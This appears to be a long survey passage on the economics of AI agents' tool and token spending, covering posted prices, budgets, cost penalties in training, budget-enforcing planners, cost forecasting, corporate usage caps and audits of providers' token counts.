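In an appendix on affordability, Wu, Lee and colleagues varied the stated price of a search from $0 to $10,000. The model had a total budget of $10,000 for answering 500 questions. Before each question, its prompt gave the price, the budget, the number of questions answered and searches made so far, and the number of searches it could still afford.

Most of the six open models searched less as the price rose, but they systematically went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its limit. Llama and Mistral responded weakly to cost, and Gemma and another Qwen model often overspent even at prices above $50. The models also made poor choices about which questions to use their searches on.

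A second version of the prompt left out only the number of searches remaining. The models could still calculate this number by dividing the remaining money by the price, but none of them controlled their use. The price was the same in both versions, so the models that cut back in the first version were probably responding to the count of remaining searches, which is a cap.

The prompt also gave the models little reason to respond to the price. It gave no value for a better answer, and unspent money had no use. At any price up to $20, the budget covered a search for every question, so it wasn't a mistake for a model to search as much at $20 as at $1. An agent that weighed a known value for each answer against the money spent might have searched much less at $20.

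The largest response to cost information comes from *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The study gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools randomly priced between 5 and 50 units a call. Some agents saw no cost information, while others saw the prices and a running total of their spending.

| | GPT-4.1 mini, no costs shown | GPT-4.1 mini, costs shown | GPT-5 nano, no costs shown | GPT-5 nano, costs shown |
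|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per task | 102 | 43 | 146 | 38 |
| Average price per call | 28 | 24 | 28 | 20 |
| Tasks within budget | 34.5% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| Tasks solved | 19.1% | 30.9% | 18.1% | 48.5% |

Calls per task, estimated roughly by dividing spending by price, fell from 3.6 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 5.2 to 1.9 for GPT-5 nano, so most of the savings came from fewer calls and a smaller part from cheaper tools. These agents clearly took some account of money. But they learned about the prices and the budget together, and choosing cheaper tools is also a sensible way to stay under a budget, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with prices alone.

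Liu, Tian and colleagues also kept the budget fixed and changed the prices of only the tools used in the benchmark's reference solutions, from a 50 percent discount to a 50 percent markup. The success rate of agents that saw the costs varied considerably with these prices, which the researchers attribute to a failure to explore alternatives. But an answer earns no credit if the agent exceeds its budget, so higher prices would lower the success rate even of an agent that ignored them. Measuring the response to price would require knowing how often the agents called each tool as its price changed.

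### Raising the budget

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget while keeping all prices fixed. It has 304 tasks with priced actions. Searching local files costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, and an automated "deep research" tool 260.

In 72 of the tasks, a cheap search finds the answer. One search and one document cost 40 units, well below the tight budget of 90. Yet Claude Sonnet exceeded its budget on 74 percent of these tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99 percent. GPT-5.4 spent little, but it often guessed from memory and got only about a quarter of the answers right.

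The researchers then repeated the 72 tasks with larger budgets.

| Budget | GPT-5.4, average spending | Claude Sonnet, average spending | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

The questions and prices were the same in every row, and even the smallest budget covered the cheap approach. An agent that bought only what was worth its price would have spent about the same amount each time, but all three agents spent more as the budget grew. Gemini used the deep research tool on 1.4 percent of the tasks at the two smaller budgets and 19.4 percent at the largest, although none of the tasks needed it.

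Another 115 tasks did need deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the deep research tool with a budget of 202 units. It used the tool on one task with a budget of 370, and on three tasks (2.6 percent) with a budget of 644. In most runs it made no tool calls. One task was to name the comics brand that a song on a 1977 album refers to. GPT-5.4 spent 228 of its 480 units on local and web searches, then gave up. The deep research tool could have found the answer (Marvel), but it cost 260 units and only 252 were left.

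*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limited the number of searches rather than the money spent. On hard web research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.8 searches when allowed 30 and 14.2 when allowed 100. The higher limit made little difference because the model usually stopped when its reasoning had reached what appeared to be an answer or a dead end.

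They then added a display that updated the agent after each step on how many calls it had used and how many remained. With an allowance of ten searches, the display had these effects:

| | Allowance of 10, no display | Allowance of 10, with display | Allowance of 100, no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 7.9 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Web pages opened per question | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Cost per question | 5.2 cents | 6.8 cents | 9.9 cents |
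| Correct answers | 10.3% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

The paper emphasizes that the agent with the display matched the accuracy of the agent with ten times the allowance, at 31 percent lower cost. But at the same allowance of ten, the display raised the cost by 31 percent. The display led the agent to use more of its budget and to use it better, which isn't surprising, since it included the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources." Showing agents how much they have left could therefore raise costs for an operator who is trying to reduce waste.

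### Does an agent trained to score well value money?

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and is rewarded for good results. If the reward depends only on a correct answer, extra calls are rational, as Ye and colleagues point out. Suppose a fifth search raises the chance of a correct answer by half a percentage point. An agent trained this way should make that search whether it costs 2 cents or $2, because the cost doesn't lower its reward. Showing the agent a price later doesn't change the habits that training rewarded.

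Posted prices can work on an agent that doesn't want money, as long as it chooses as if it were maximizing value minus price. It might do that because it follows instructions or because it has learned from human writing that people prefer to pay less. Experiments with shopping tasks suggest that agents can choose this way. *PriceBench* (2026) tested how language models respond to price, quality and brand when they book on a user's behalf. It found that 21 models preferred lower prices, and GPT-5.4 was among the eight most price-sensitive.

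For ten of those models, a linear response to price fits best, so a $50 discount has the same effect on a $100 option as on an $800 one, as quasi-linear utility assumes. For another ten, a logarithmic response fits better, so the same discount has less effect on the $800 option.

GPT-5.4 can therefore weigh prices when booking, even though it did poorly with priced tools in *EcoAgent-Bench*. One likely reason is that a booking agent can compare finished offers, whereas an agent deciding whether to search has to estimate what the search will find. The user also asked the agent to consider the booking price, while the cost of the agent's own work is usually someone else's concern.

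*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) provides evidence that estimating the value of a call is harder than doing the arithmetic. The paper expresses the cost of an action as a discount on the reward. If a search multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the agent has an 80 percent chance of being right after searching, then searching is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the full reward. The agent should search only if its chance of being right without searching is below 72 percent. If a search halves the reward, the threshold drops to 40 percent.

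In a toy problem where the prompt gave all the probabilities, even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy. In more realistic tasks, agents had to judge the probabilities themselves and fell short of the best policy. Reinforcement learning that included the cost didn't fully close the gap. Ding and colleagues got better decisions by adding estimated probabilities to the prompt. For factual questions, they asked the model how confident it was and adjusted its stated confidence using past results, which cut the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

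A direct test of a posted price would tell the agent how many cents a correct answer is worth, set no cap, and vary only the price per call. None of these experiments does all three. Ding and colleagues come closest, but they set the cost as a share of the reward instead of a fixed charge.

Most of the evidence also comes from models older or smaller than those providers now sell. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did much better than the other three models in *EcoAgent-Bench*, but they ran in a different setup. The researchers calculated these two models' "cost" afterward from running time and file changes, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they economize.

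### Charging for calls during training

Developers can give an agent a reason to use less by penalizing resource use in its training reward. The simplest penalty is a fixed deduction for every call. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each call deducts 0.05, a call increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. The deduction is a static posted price, charged in points instead of money.

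*Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a translation tool, criticizes this flat penalty because it is just as large for languages where the model needs the tool. This shouldn't matter for a fully trained agent, because the benefit of a call that corrects the answer easily outweighs the 0.05-point penalty. The problem arises earlier in training, when the agent uses the tool badly and its calls rarely help. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty at this stage can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. One of the comparison models that Ye and colleagues trained drifted toward making no calls.

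Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. *Translate-R1* applies the penalty only once the model has answered a question correctly without the tool in a set number of attempts. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows each task some calls without a penalty, so a task that takes four calls has no penalty until the seventh. It needs some penalty because it also rewards agents for covering all the required steps, which by itself encourages extra calls.

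Ye and colleagues set a reference budget for each task before training, based on how many calls a pared-down solution takes. A correct answer earns 1 point, multiplied by

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − *u*)),

where *u* is the number of calls divided by the reference budget, and γ sets how steeply the reward falls with each call. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero.) Repeated calls count twice, and missing evidence raises *u* as well, so an agent can't gain by skipping the research. For a task with a reference budget of five calls, no repeats and no missing evidence, a correct answer earns:

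| Calls | Reward with γ = 1 | Reward with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

During training, prompts tagged "low effort" are paired with a steep curve and prompts tagged "high effort" with a gentler one. Users can later choose either tag. On one GAIA task, the original model made 15 calls, while the trained model made 3 at low effort and 7 at high effort, and all three answers were correct.

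Across three model sizes and two tags, five of the six combinations made fewer calls and solved more GAIA tasks than the original model. The sixth solved as many with 58.6 percent fewer calls. On four other question sets, the largest and smallest models maintained or improved their accuracy with fewer calls, but the middle one became less accurate.

This is good evidence that charging for calls in training can remove waste. But the trained agent learned to respond to only two tags, and nobody has shown that it would treat 2 cents differently from 5. An operator could switch agents to low effort when its posted price is high, but that would be cruder than letting them weigh the price. Liu, Tian and colleagues argue that training alone can't keep up when tools and prices change often, because the agent would need frequent, expensive retraining.

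### Letting other software decide

A separate program can decide which tool calls to allow, so the agent doesn't have to weigh costs itself. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a model's internal state and predict whether the model needs help with a question. They let the model use a tool only on the questions with the greatest predicted need. With searches capped at 40 percent of the entity questions, scores were up to 5 points higher than when the models decided for themselves when to search.

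Part of that gain comes from the classifier ranking all the questions before assigning any searches, an advantage that an operator wouldn't have. The models took the questions in order and lost access to search once they reached the cap. The classifier also made some results worse. On real user questions with no cap, it had GPT-OSS-120B search nearly twice as often, and the score fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

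Liu, Tian and colleagues use a planner called INTENT, which checks each tool call before the agent makes it:

1. A second model simulates the rest of the task, assuming that every call succeeds. This reveals which tools the agent intends to use.
2. For each call, the planner estimates the probability that it will give the agent what it wants.
3. It divides the price by that probability to allow for retries. A call that costs 12 units and works 40 percent of the time has an expected cost of 30.
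4. If the expected total exceeds the remaining budget, the planner blocks the call and shows the agent the projected plan, so the agent can look for a cheaper one.

Suppose an agent with 50 units left plans to make that 12-unit call and then a 20-unit call that works 80 percent of the time. The listed prices add up to only 32, but the expected cost is 30 + 25 = 55, so the planner blocks the first call. (The operator can also scale this estimate down to accept more risk.)

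With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 30.9 percent when it only saw the costs. GPT-5 nano improved from 48.5 to 76 percent. Both always stayed within budget and spent less on tools. Much simpler software that only cut off plans that went over budget raised the success rates to 44.9 and 57.2 percent, so a good part of the improvement came from simply enforcing the cap. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as showing the agent its costs, and the tool budget doesn't include their cost.

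Both the classifier and the planner enforce a cap, so they don't stop an agent with money left from making a search that is worth 1 cent but costs 2 cents. A controller could instead enforce the price by allowing a search only if the predicted increase in the chance of a correct answer, multiplied by the value of a correct answer, exceeds 2 cents. That requires predicting how much a search will help, and Wu, Lee and colleagues had much less success with this than with predicting whether a search was needed. Their classifiers for usefulness improved only slightly and inconsistently on the models' own choices, because the benefit of a search depends on what it returns and how well the model uses it.

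## Can an agent know what a request will cost before making it?

An agent can estimate the cost of its next model call quite closely, but it can rarely do so for a whole task. The price per token is set in advance, but the number of tokens depends on how the work goes. If an agent knows how likely each possible bill is, it still does best by choosing honestly. In tests, however, agents usually underestimated how many tokens they would use, and an agent that underestimates its bill will overuse a resource even at the right price.

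### Four prices in one bill

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole conversation again each time. Providers charge much less for text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one call as

*C* = *p<sub>r</sub>R* + *p<sub>w</sub>W* + *p<sub>u</sub>U* + *p<sub>o</sub>O*.

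Here *R* is the number of tokens read from the cache, *W* the number of new tokens written to it, *U* the number of new input tokens that bypass it, and *O* the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the matching price per token. At Claude Opus 5.5's standard rates, a million tokens cost $0.20 to read from the cache, $5 to write to it, $4 as uncached input and $20 as output.

Suppose an agent opens a web page of 2,500 tokens and writes 500 tokens in response. The page goes into the cache, so *U* is zero. The bill then depends on how long the conversation already is:

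| Conversation so far | Cache read | Cache write | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 0.1 cents | 1.25 cents | 1 cent | 2.35 cents |
| 100,000 tokens | 2 cents | 1.25 cents | 1 cent | 4.25 cents |
| 500,000 tokens | 10 cents | 1.25 cents | 1 cent | 12.25 cents |

The agent can work out most of this in advance, because it knows how long the conversation is. But the page stays in the conversation, and rereading it adds 0.05 cents to every later call, or 2 cents over 40 calls. The full cost of opening the page therefore depends on how many more calls the agent makes. The cache can also expire while the agent waits for a slow tool. Writing 100,000 tokens to the cache again costs 50 cents, while reading them from it would have cost 2 cents.

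Park and colleagues found that cache reads made up as much as 73 percent of the cost of the long sessions they analyzed. Among sessions with conversations of similar length, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as those with fewer.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed bill for a five-day session in which a laboratory agent used simulations to search for promising cobalt compounds. The session's 56.1 million input tokens cost about $47 and would have cost $281 without caching. The main agent, which kept extending one long conversation, got about 96 percent of its input from the cache. A second agent, which handled short, separate requests about molecular structures, got about 46 percent. Both agents ran on GPT-5.5 at the same listed rates, but the second used 8 percent of the input tokens and accounted for 27 percent of the spending.

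### Same task, different bill

The number of tokens an agent uses can vary widely, even with the same model and instructions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave eight models the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each model tried each problem four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another.

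Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off as spending increased. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

Experts' judgments of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the problems they expected a programmer to solve within 15 minutes, 6.7 percent took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. This is a reason for caution about proposals such as the model in *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), which would estimate token use from the size measures that software teams already use. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real projects.

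The cost of a long project may be easier to predict, because cheap and expensive steps partly cancel out. In *AlphaLab* (2026), five runs of the main phase of one research project each used 74 to 97 million input tokens and cost about $50 to $70.

### How well agents predict their own use

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to predict their token use before starting, and let them inspect the code and run commands first. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so the predictions accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task itself, though GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 percent as much.

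In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can estimate a task's cost as a range and revise it as they work. Five frontier models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered research questions, fixed software and managed a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without a spending limit, then replayed it to the same model one step at a time. At each step, they asked the model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible.

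Models that performed well on the tasks did not always forecast well. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8 percent, but only 23.1 percent of its ranges contained the true remaining cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded less often, but 36.5 percent of its ranges contained the true cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness. In one passage they say this number refers to the accuracy of the ranges, and in another they say it refers to predictions of success or failure. The correlation is also based on at most 20 pairs of model and task, so the true relationship could be considerably stronger or weaker. The evidence of bias is clearer, because in all 20 pairs the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

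Software trained on past runs can give more reliable cost ranges than the agents themselves. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected 11,712 runs by six models and trained a predictor that needs no extra model calls. At the start of a task, the agents' own 90 percent ranges contained the actual cost only 52.7 percent of the time, while the predictor's ranges contained it 82 percent of the time but were about twice as wide. The predictor's single best guess at the start was no better on average than the strongest competing method's. Once calls had been completed, its error was about 28 percent smaller.

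Token use is far easier to predict for a single call than for a whole task. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, the predictor was off by 144,000 tokens on average for a whole task, but by only about 65 for the next call, because the length of that call's input is already known.

Newer models may predict their resource use more accurately. In Bai and colleagues' tests, each generation of Claude Sonnet did so better than the one before. But some of the variation in use is random and can't be forecast.

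### When the cheaper model costs more

The model with the lowest price per token may not be the cheapest for an agent to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of eight models on each of nine sets of questions. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8 percent, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total.

The main reason is that some models generate much longer hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. On one competition math problem, GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 output tokens at $14 per million, for 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash was priced at only $3 per million but produced 12,335 tokens, for 3.7 cents. Both answers were correct. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70 percent.

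In a revised version with 12 sets of tasks, including agent tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower listed price cost more in 32 percent of comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80 percent below GPT-5.4's, yet it cost 38 percent more across all the tasks. Some models reasoned for longer than others, and some took up to ten times as many turns. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open models use 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes cancels out their lower prices.

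The largest reversal, a factor of 28 between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, is less informative than it looks because Haiku ran with extended reasoning turned off. The cost totals also don't measure accuracy, so a more expensive model may have given better answers.

An operator can prevent many of these mistakes by posting each model's average bill next to its rate. The averages have to be specific to the kind of task. On simple factual questions, GPT-5.2 cost $69 in total and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41, but on competition math GPT-5.2 was cheaper, at $6 compared with $9. Averages also don't predict a single bill well. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same math questions six times, the most expensive run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the cheapest, and up to 9.7 times as many.

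### Honest choice with an uncertain bill

The argument that honest choice is dominant doesn't require the agent to know its exact bill. If *B*(*s*) is the uncertain bill for option *s*, the agent should pick the option with the largest

E[*t*(*s*)] − E[*B*(*s*)],

its expected value minus its expected charge. The agent cannot change the rates, so acting on false values would only lead it to an option with a lower expected payoff.

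Suppose a research job is worth 30 cents. It costs 10 cents four times out of five and 60 cents otherwise, for an average of 20 cents. If the agent can't stop a job partway, it should still start this one, because it gains 10 cents on average. One time in five it loses 30 cents, but starting was still the right decision given the information it had.

This assumes that the principal cares only about the average. A principal that can't afford a 60-cent bill might sensibly refuse the job. It also assumes that other agents don't affect the bill. On servers the operator runs itself, heavy traffic from others can push an agent's conversation out of the cache. If the operator then charges the uncached rate, the agent's best choice can depend on what the others do. The operator can restore the dominant strategy by guaranteeing the cached rate for a stated time, even if the text has left the cache.

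Biased forecasts do more damage. Suppose the agent with five searches pays by the token and expects a 2-cent search to cost 0.9 cents. It makes the fourth search, which is worth 1 cent, and the net gain falls from 13 cents to 12, even though the agent hasn't misrepresented anything. An agent that expects to use half as many tokens as it will behaves as though the price were half as high. The operator could double the price to compensate, but agents with accurate forecasts would then use too little, so correcting the forecasts is safer.

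Even unbiased forecasts can mislead an agent that compares many options. Suppose a job is worth 17 cents, and each of five services would charge 20 cents for it. The agent's forecast for each service is equally likely to be 15 or 25 cents. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one forecast is 15, so the agent nearly always starts a job it should refuse. It can avoid this mistake if it knows how unreliable its forecasts are and puts less trust in unusually low ones.

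### Who pays when a job runs over

An operator can also change the terms so that the agent doesn't need such an accurate forecast. Suppose the same research job is worth 30 cents if completed, and any run that passes 10 cents will need another 50 cents to finish. The table shows each side's gain in cents, with the worst case in brackets.

| Terms | Principal's average gain | Operator's average gain | Total |
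|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, agent always finishes | 10 (−30) | 0 (0) | 10 |
| Metered, agent stops at 10 cents | 14 (−10) | 0 (0) | 14 |
| Fixed price of 20 cents | 10 (10) | 0 (−40) | 10 |
| Metered, charge never exceeds 30 cents | 16 (0) | −6 (−30) | 10 |

A fixed price per task moves the risk to the operator, which can usually bear it more easily. One such job costs 20 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 20 cents, so a hundred independent jobs cost $20 on average, with a standard deviation of only $2. An operator with many similar jobs needs to know only their average cost, which it can calculate from its logs, though Bai and colleagues expect metered pricing to remain the most practical option until forecasts improve.

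The larger problem with a fixed price is that it distorts incentives. If the agent controls the work, it has no reason to stop once it has paid, even when finishing will cost the operator 50 cents and produce only 30 cents of value. If the operator runs the job, it has a reason to save tokens but may cut corners. Paying only for results that pass a test would help prevent this, where such a test exists.

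Fixed prices can also attract mostly expensive jobs. If agents could tell which jobs would be cheap, they would pay for those by the token and use the fixed price only for the expensive ones. Agents forecast costs poorly, which limits this problem, but the operator should still make them choose between the two prices before the work begins. Otherwise an agent can start a job at the per-token price and switch to the fixed price once the job starts to cost more than expected.

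**A quote with a ceiling splits the risk.** The principal pays the metered charge up to 30 cents, and the operator covers anything above that. In the example, the operator loses an average of 6 cents a job, which it could recover with a 6-cent fee on each job. The ceiling also weakens the agent's incentive to stop. Once the charge reaches 10 cents, the agent will owe at most another 20 for a result worth 30, so it continues even though the remaining work will cost 50. A budget cap, by contrast, leaves the risk with the principal, who pays up to the limit and may get nothing for it.

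**The option to stop midway produces the highest total,** because nobody pays for work that costs more than it is worth. The principal still loses what it spent on the abandoned job. The agent should ignore money already spent and continue only if the expected value of finishing exceeds the expected remaining cost.

Real agents detect a failing run later than the agent in the example. In Lin and colleagues' tests, models that had used 60 percent of the budget still rated failing tasks feasible more than 70 percent of the time. Even so, stopping each run as soon as the model rated the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

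Ouyang and colleagues used their predictor to decide when to stop recorded GPT-5.4 runs. This used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than a fixed token limit while letting the same share of runs finish. They didn't measure whether the finished runs had solved the problem.

A fixed price for each call would combine some of these advantages. The operator would quote the charge just before the call, based on the length of the conversation, and absorb the small error in its forecast. At $20 per million output tokens, an error of 65 tokens comes to about a tenth of a cent. The agent would know the exact price of each call before making it and could stop after any call. It would still have to judge how many more calls the task needs, so an agent that is too optimistic about finishing would still overspend.

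## Who pays the charge, and can it be enforced?

The agent's principal pays the charge, so a price affects the agent only if someone builds it into the agent's instructions, training or allowance. Within one company, an operator can make the charge hard to avoid by sending every call through a gateway that reserves credit before the call begins. Trusting the token count is harder, because a seller paid by the token earns more when it reports or generates more tokens.

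### The agent has no money to lose

In *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that an agent belonging to the chief executive of Maxio wasted $1,000 in tokens over one weekend. The company paid, and the agent lost nothing. A charge can influence an agent like this only through its principal, who can tell it to spend less, choose a model trained with a penalty for each call, or give it an allowance.

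If the principal does none of these, the price still affects whether the principal runs the agent, but it can't reduce the agent's waste while it runs. Suppose the agent in the five-search example ignores prices. At 2 cents a search, the principal pays 10 cents for 20.5 cents of value and keeps the agent running, even though two of the searches are wasted. If the operator raises the price to 5 cents, the bill rises to 25 cents and the principal switches the agent off. An agent that took the 5-cent price into account would have made two searches and netted the principal 6 cents.

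### When a company charges its own teams

Inside a company, even the person using the agent usually doesn't pay. Accenture partly changed this on October 1, 2026. Many employees now get $29 of Claude use a month from central funds and must find a project or team to pay for the rest (Cox, 2026, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*). An employee who uses $500 a month adds $471 to the costs of a project or team. The first $29 still costs the project or team nothing, so it is charged only for heavier users.

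Some employees tried to avoid the charge by upgrading to a Premium plan, which includes $250 of use a week, or about $1,080 a month. The heavy users whose messages Cox saw put their usual spending at roughly $500 to $1,000, so their projects would again pay nothing for an extra token. Upgrading in this way moves the bill to another account without reducing use.

Other companies had been rewarding AI use instead of charging for it. Uber ranked its engineers by how much they used AI tools. Amazon had a similar leaderboard, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Such a reward works like a negative price. If every search improved an employee's standing by the equivalent of 1 cent, the employee would benefit from making even useless searches.

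Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, as Cox also reported in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (2026). This doesn't prove that most of the use was wasteful. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

### Caps came before prices

Uber responded by capping each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An employee with two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also introduced caps.

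Uber also improved its caching, changed its default model and began to show engineers the hourly cost of their use. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that the cost per token fell while the number of employees using frontier AI tools quadrupled. But Uber's chief technology officer didn't say whether total use had risen or fallen. Since the company changed several things at once, we can't tell whether seeing the cost led anyone to use less.

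Citi is a real example of the shared credit pool. It told employees that the whole bank drew tokens from one pool, with heavier users taking more. *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, says Citi switched off Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on June 24. Switching off a model has the same effect as an infinite price. It blocks even the jobs that are worth the model's cost, which a surcharge would have let through.

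Citi acted in the same month that billing by use replaced its flat subscription. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive* describes the same pattern at other companies, including one whose AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month. These cases are good evidence that companies respond to a charge per token, but not that the agents do.

Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing employees' AI use because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. This argument is stronger against caps than against prices, since a price lets employees continue any use that is worth paying for. If one employee's experiments also teach colleagues something, the company can charge that employee less than the full cost.

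### Outside customers

An outside customer spends its own money, so the charge is a real loss to it even if nobody sets an internal budget. The operator, however, has fewer ways to influence the customer's agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have:

- **One organization governs every agent.** It can change their instructions, models and allowances as well as the price.
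- **Several organizations share an environment under agreed rules.** An operator can set prices and refuse access, but it can't retrain a customer's agent.
- **Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.** Each seller can charge for its own service, but nobody can post a price for the congestion that the agents cause together.

Outside customers also have more reason than a company's own departments to doubt the meter, because a seller that overcharges a customer keeps the money. A company gains nothing overall by overcharging its own departments.

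### Why a seller gains from a higher count

A model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus." A model might generate the word as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus," but the seller could report four, "Da," "ma," "s" and "cus." The customer receives the same word either way and can't see which tokens the model generated.

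The seller's profit on an answer is

price per token × tokens reported − cost of the tokens generated.

Reporting more tokens raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Competition can strengthen a seller's incentive to overreport. A seller that advertises half its rival's price and reports twice as many tokens earns the same revenue per answer while looking cheaper.

Requiring sellers to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token would let customers challenge implausible counts, but it wouldn't prevent all overcharging. The paper proves that finding the highest plausible count is computationally intractable in general, but a dishonest seller needs only a plausible count above the true one. In a test with 600 prompts, a simple procedure raised the charge by up to 11.2 percent on one small Llama model while reporting only plausible tokens. That was with a setting that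 allowed the model many unlikely tokens, and the overcharge fell to 1.8 and 0.28 percent under two stricter settings. The test isn't evidence that any provider overcharges this way.

### Paying by the character

The remedy that the paper proposes is to charge for characters instead of tokens. The argument has two steps:

1. If two ways of dividing the same text had different prices, the seller would gain by reporting the more expensive one. An honest seller must therefore earn the same for a given text, however the model divided it.
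2. Single characters are themselves possible tokens. If the bill is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the price of any text must then equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

Suppose tokens cost $20 per million and contain four characters on average. The seller can instead charge $5 per million characters and earn about the same overall. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it costs 0.004 cents whether the seller reports two tokens or four. The seller's margin then varies, because text with shorter tokens costs more per character to generate.

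Customers pay for hidden reasoning, but they can count characters only in the text they receive. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, for example, return only a short summary of their reasoning, according to *Token Inflation* (2026).

### Auditing the count

An independent auditor could check the seller's token count. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), the auditor sends the seller a series of prompts and compares each reported count with an estimate of how many tokens the model would normally use for that text. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the reported count is higher than the estimate and falls when it is lower. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the seller.

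If the seller is honest, the differences average out to zero, so the expected score stays at 1 and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5 percent. A dishonest seller's score compounds, so if it rises by 5 percent per answer, it passes 20 after 62 answers. In the experiments, the auditor caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers.

The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, which the seller of a proprietary model may refuse to share unless the law requires it. *Token Inflation* adds that an audit is only as reliable as its evidence, which the provider often controls. It concludes that independent verification requires tying the token count to trusted execution, meaning a protected computing environment that can produce a verifiable record of what it ran.

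### More reasoning than the answer needs

An accurate count doesn't stop a seller from generating too many tokens. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a seller that can run its model with little reasoning or a lot. The seller charges 25 percent more than its cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
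|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Cost to seller | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Seller's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Total gain | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The user would gain only 38 cents from the best rival service, so the user stays with the first seller whether it uses little reasoning or much. The seller chooses much reasoning because that earns it four times the profit, even though the extra reasoning costs 75 cents and adds only 40 cents of value. In experiments with open models on math, science and open-ended questions, this incentive made the market up to 19 percent inefficient.

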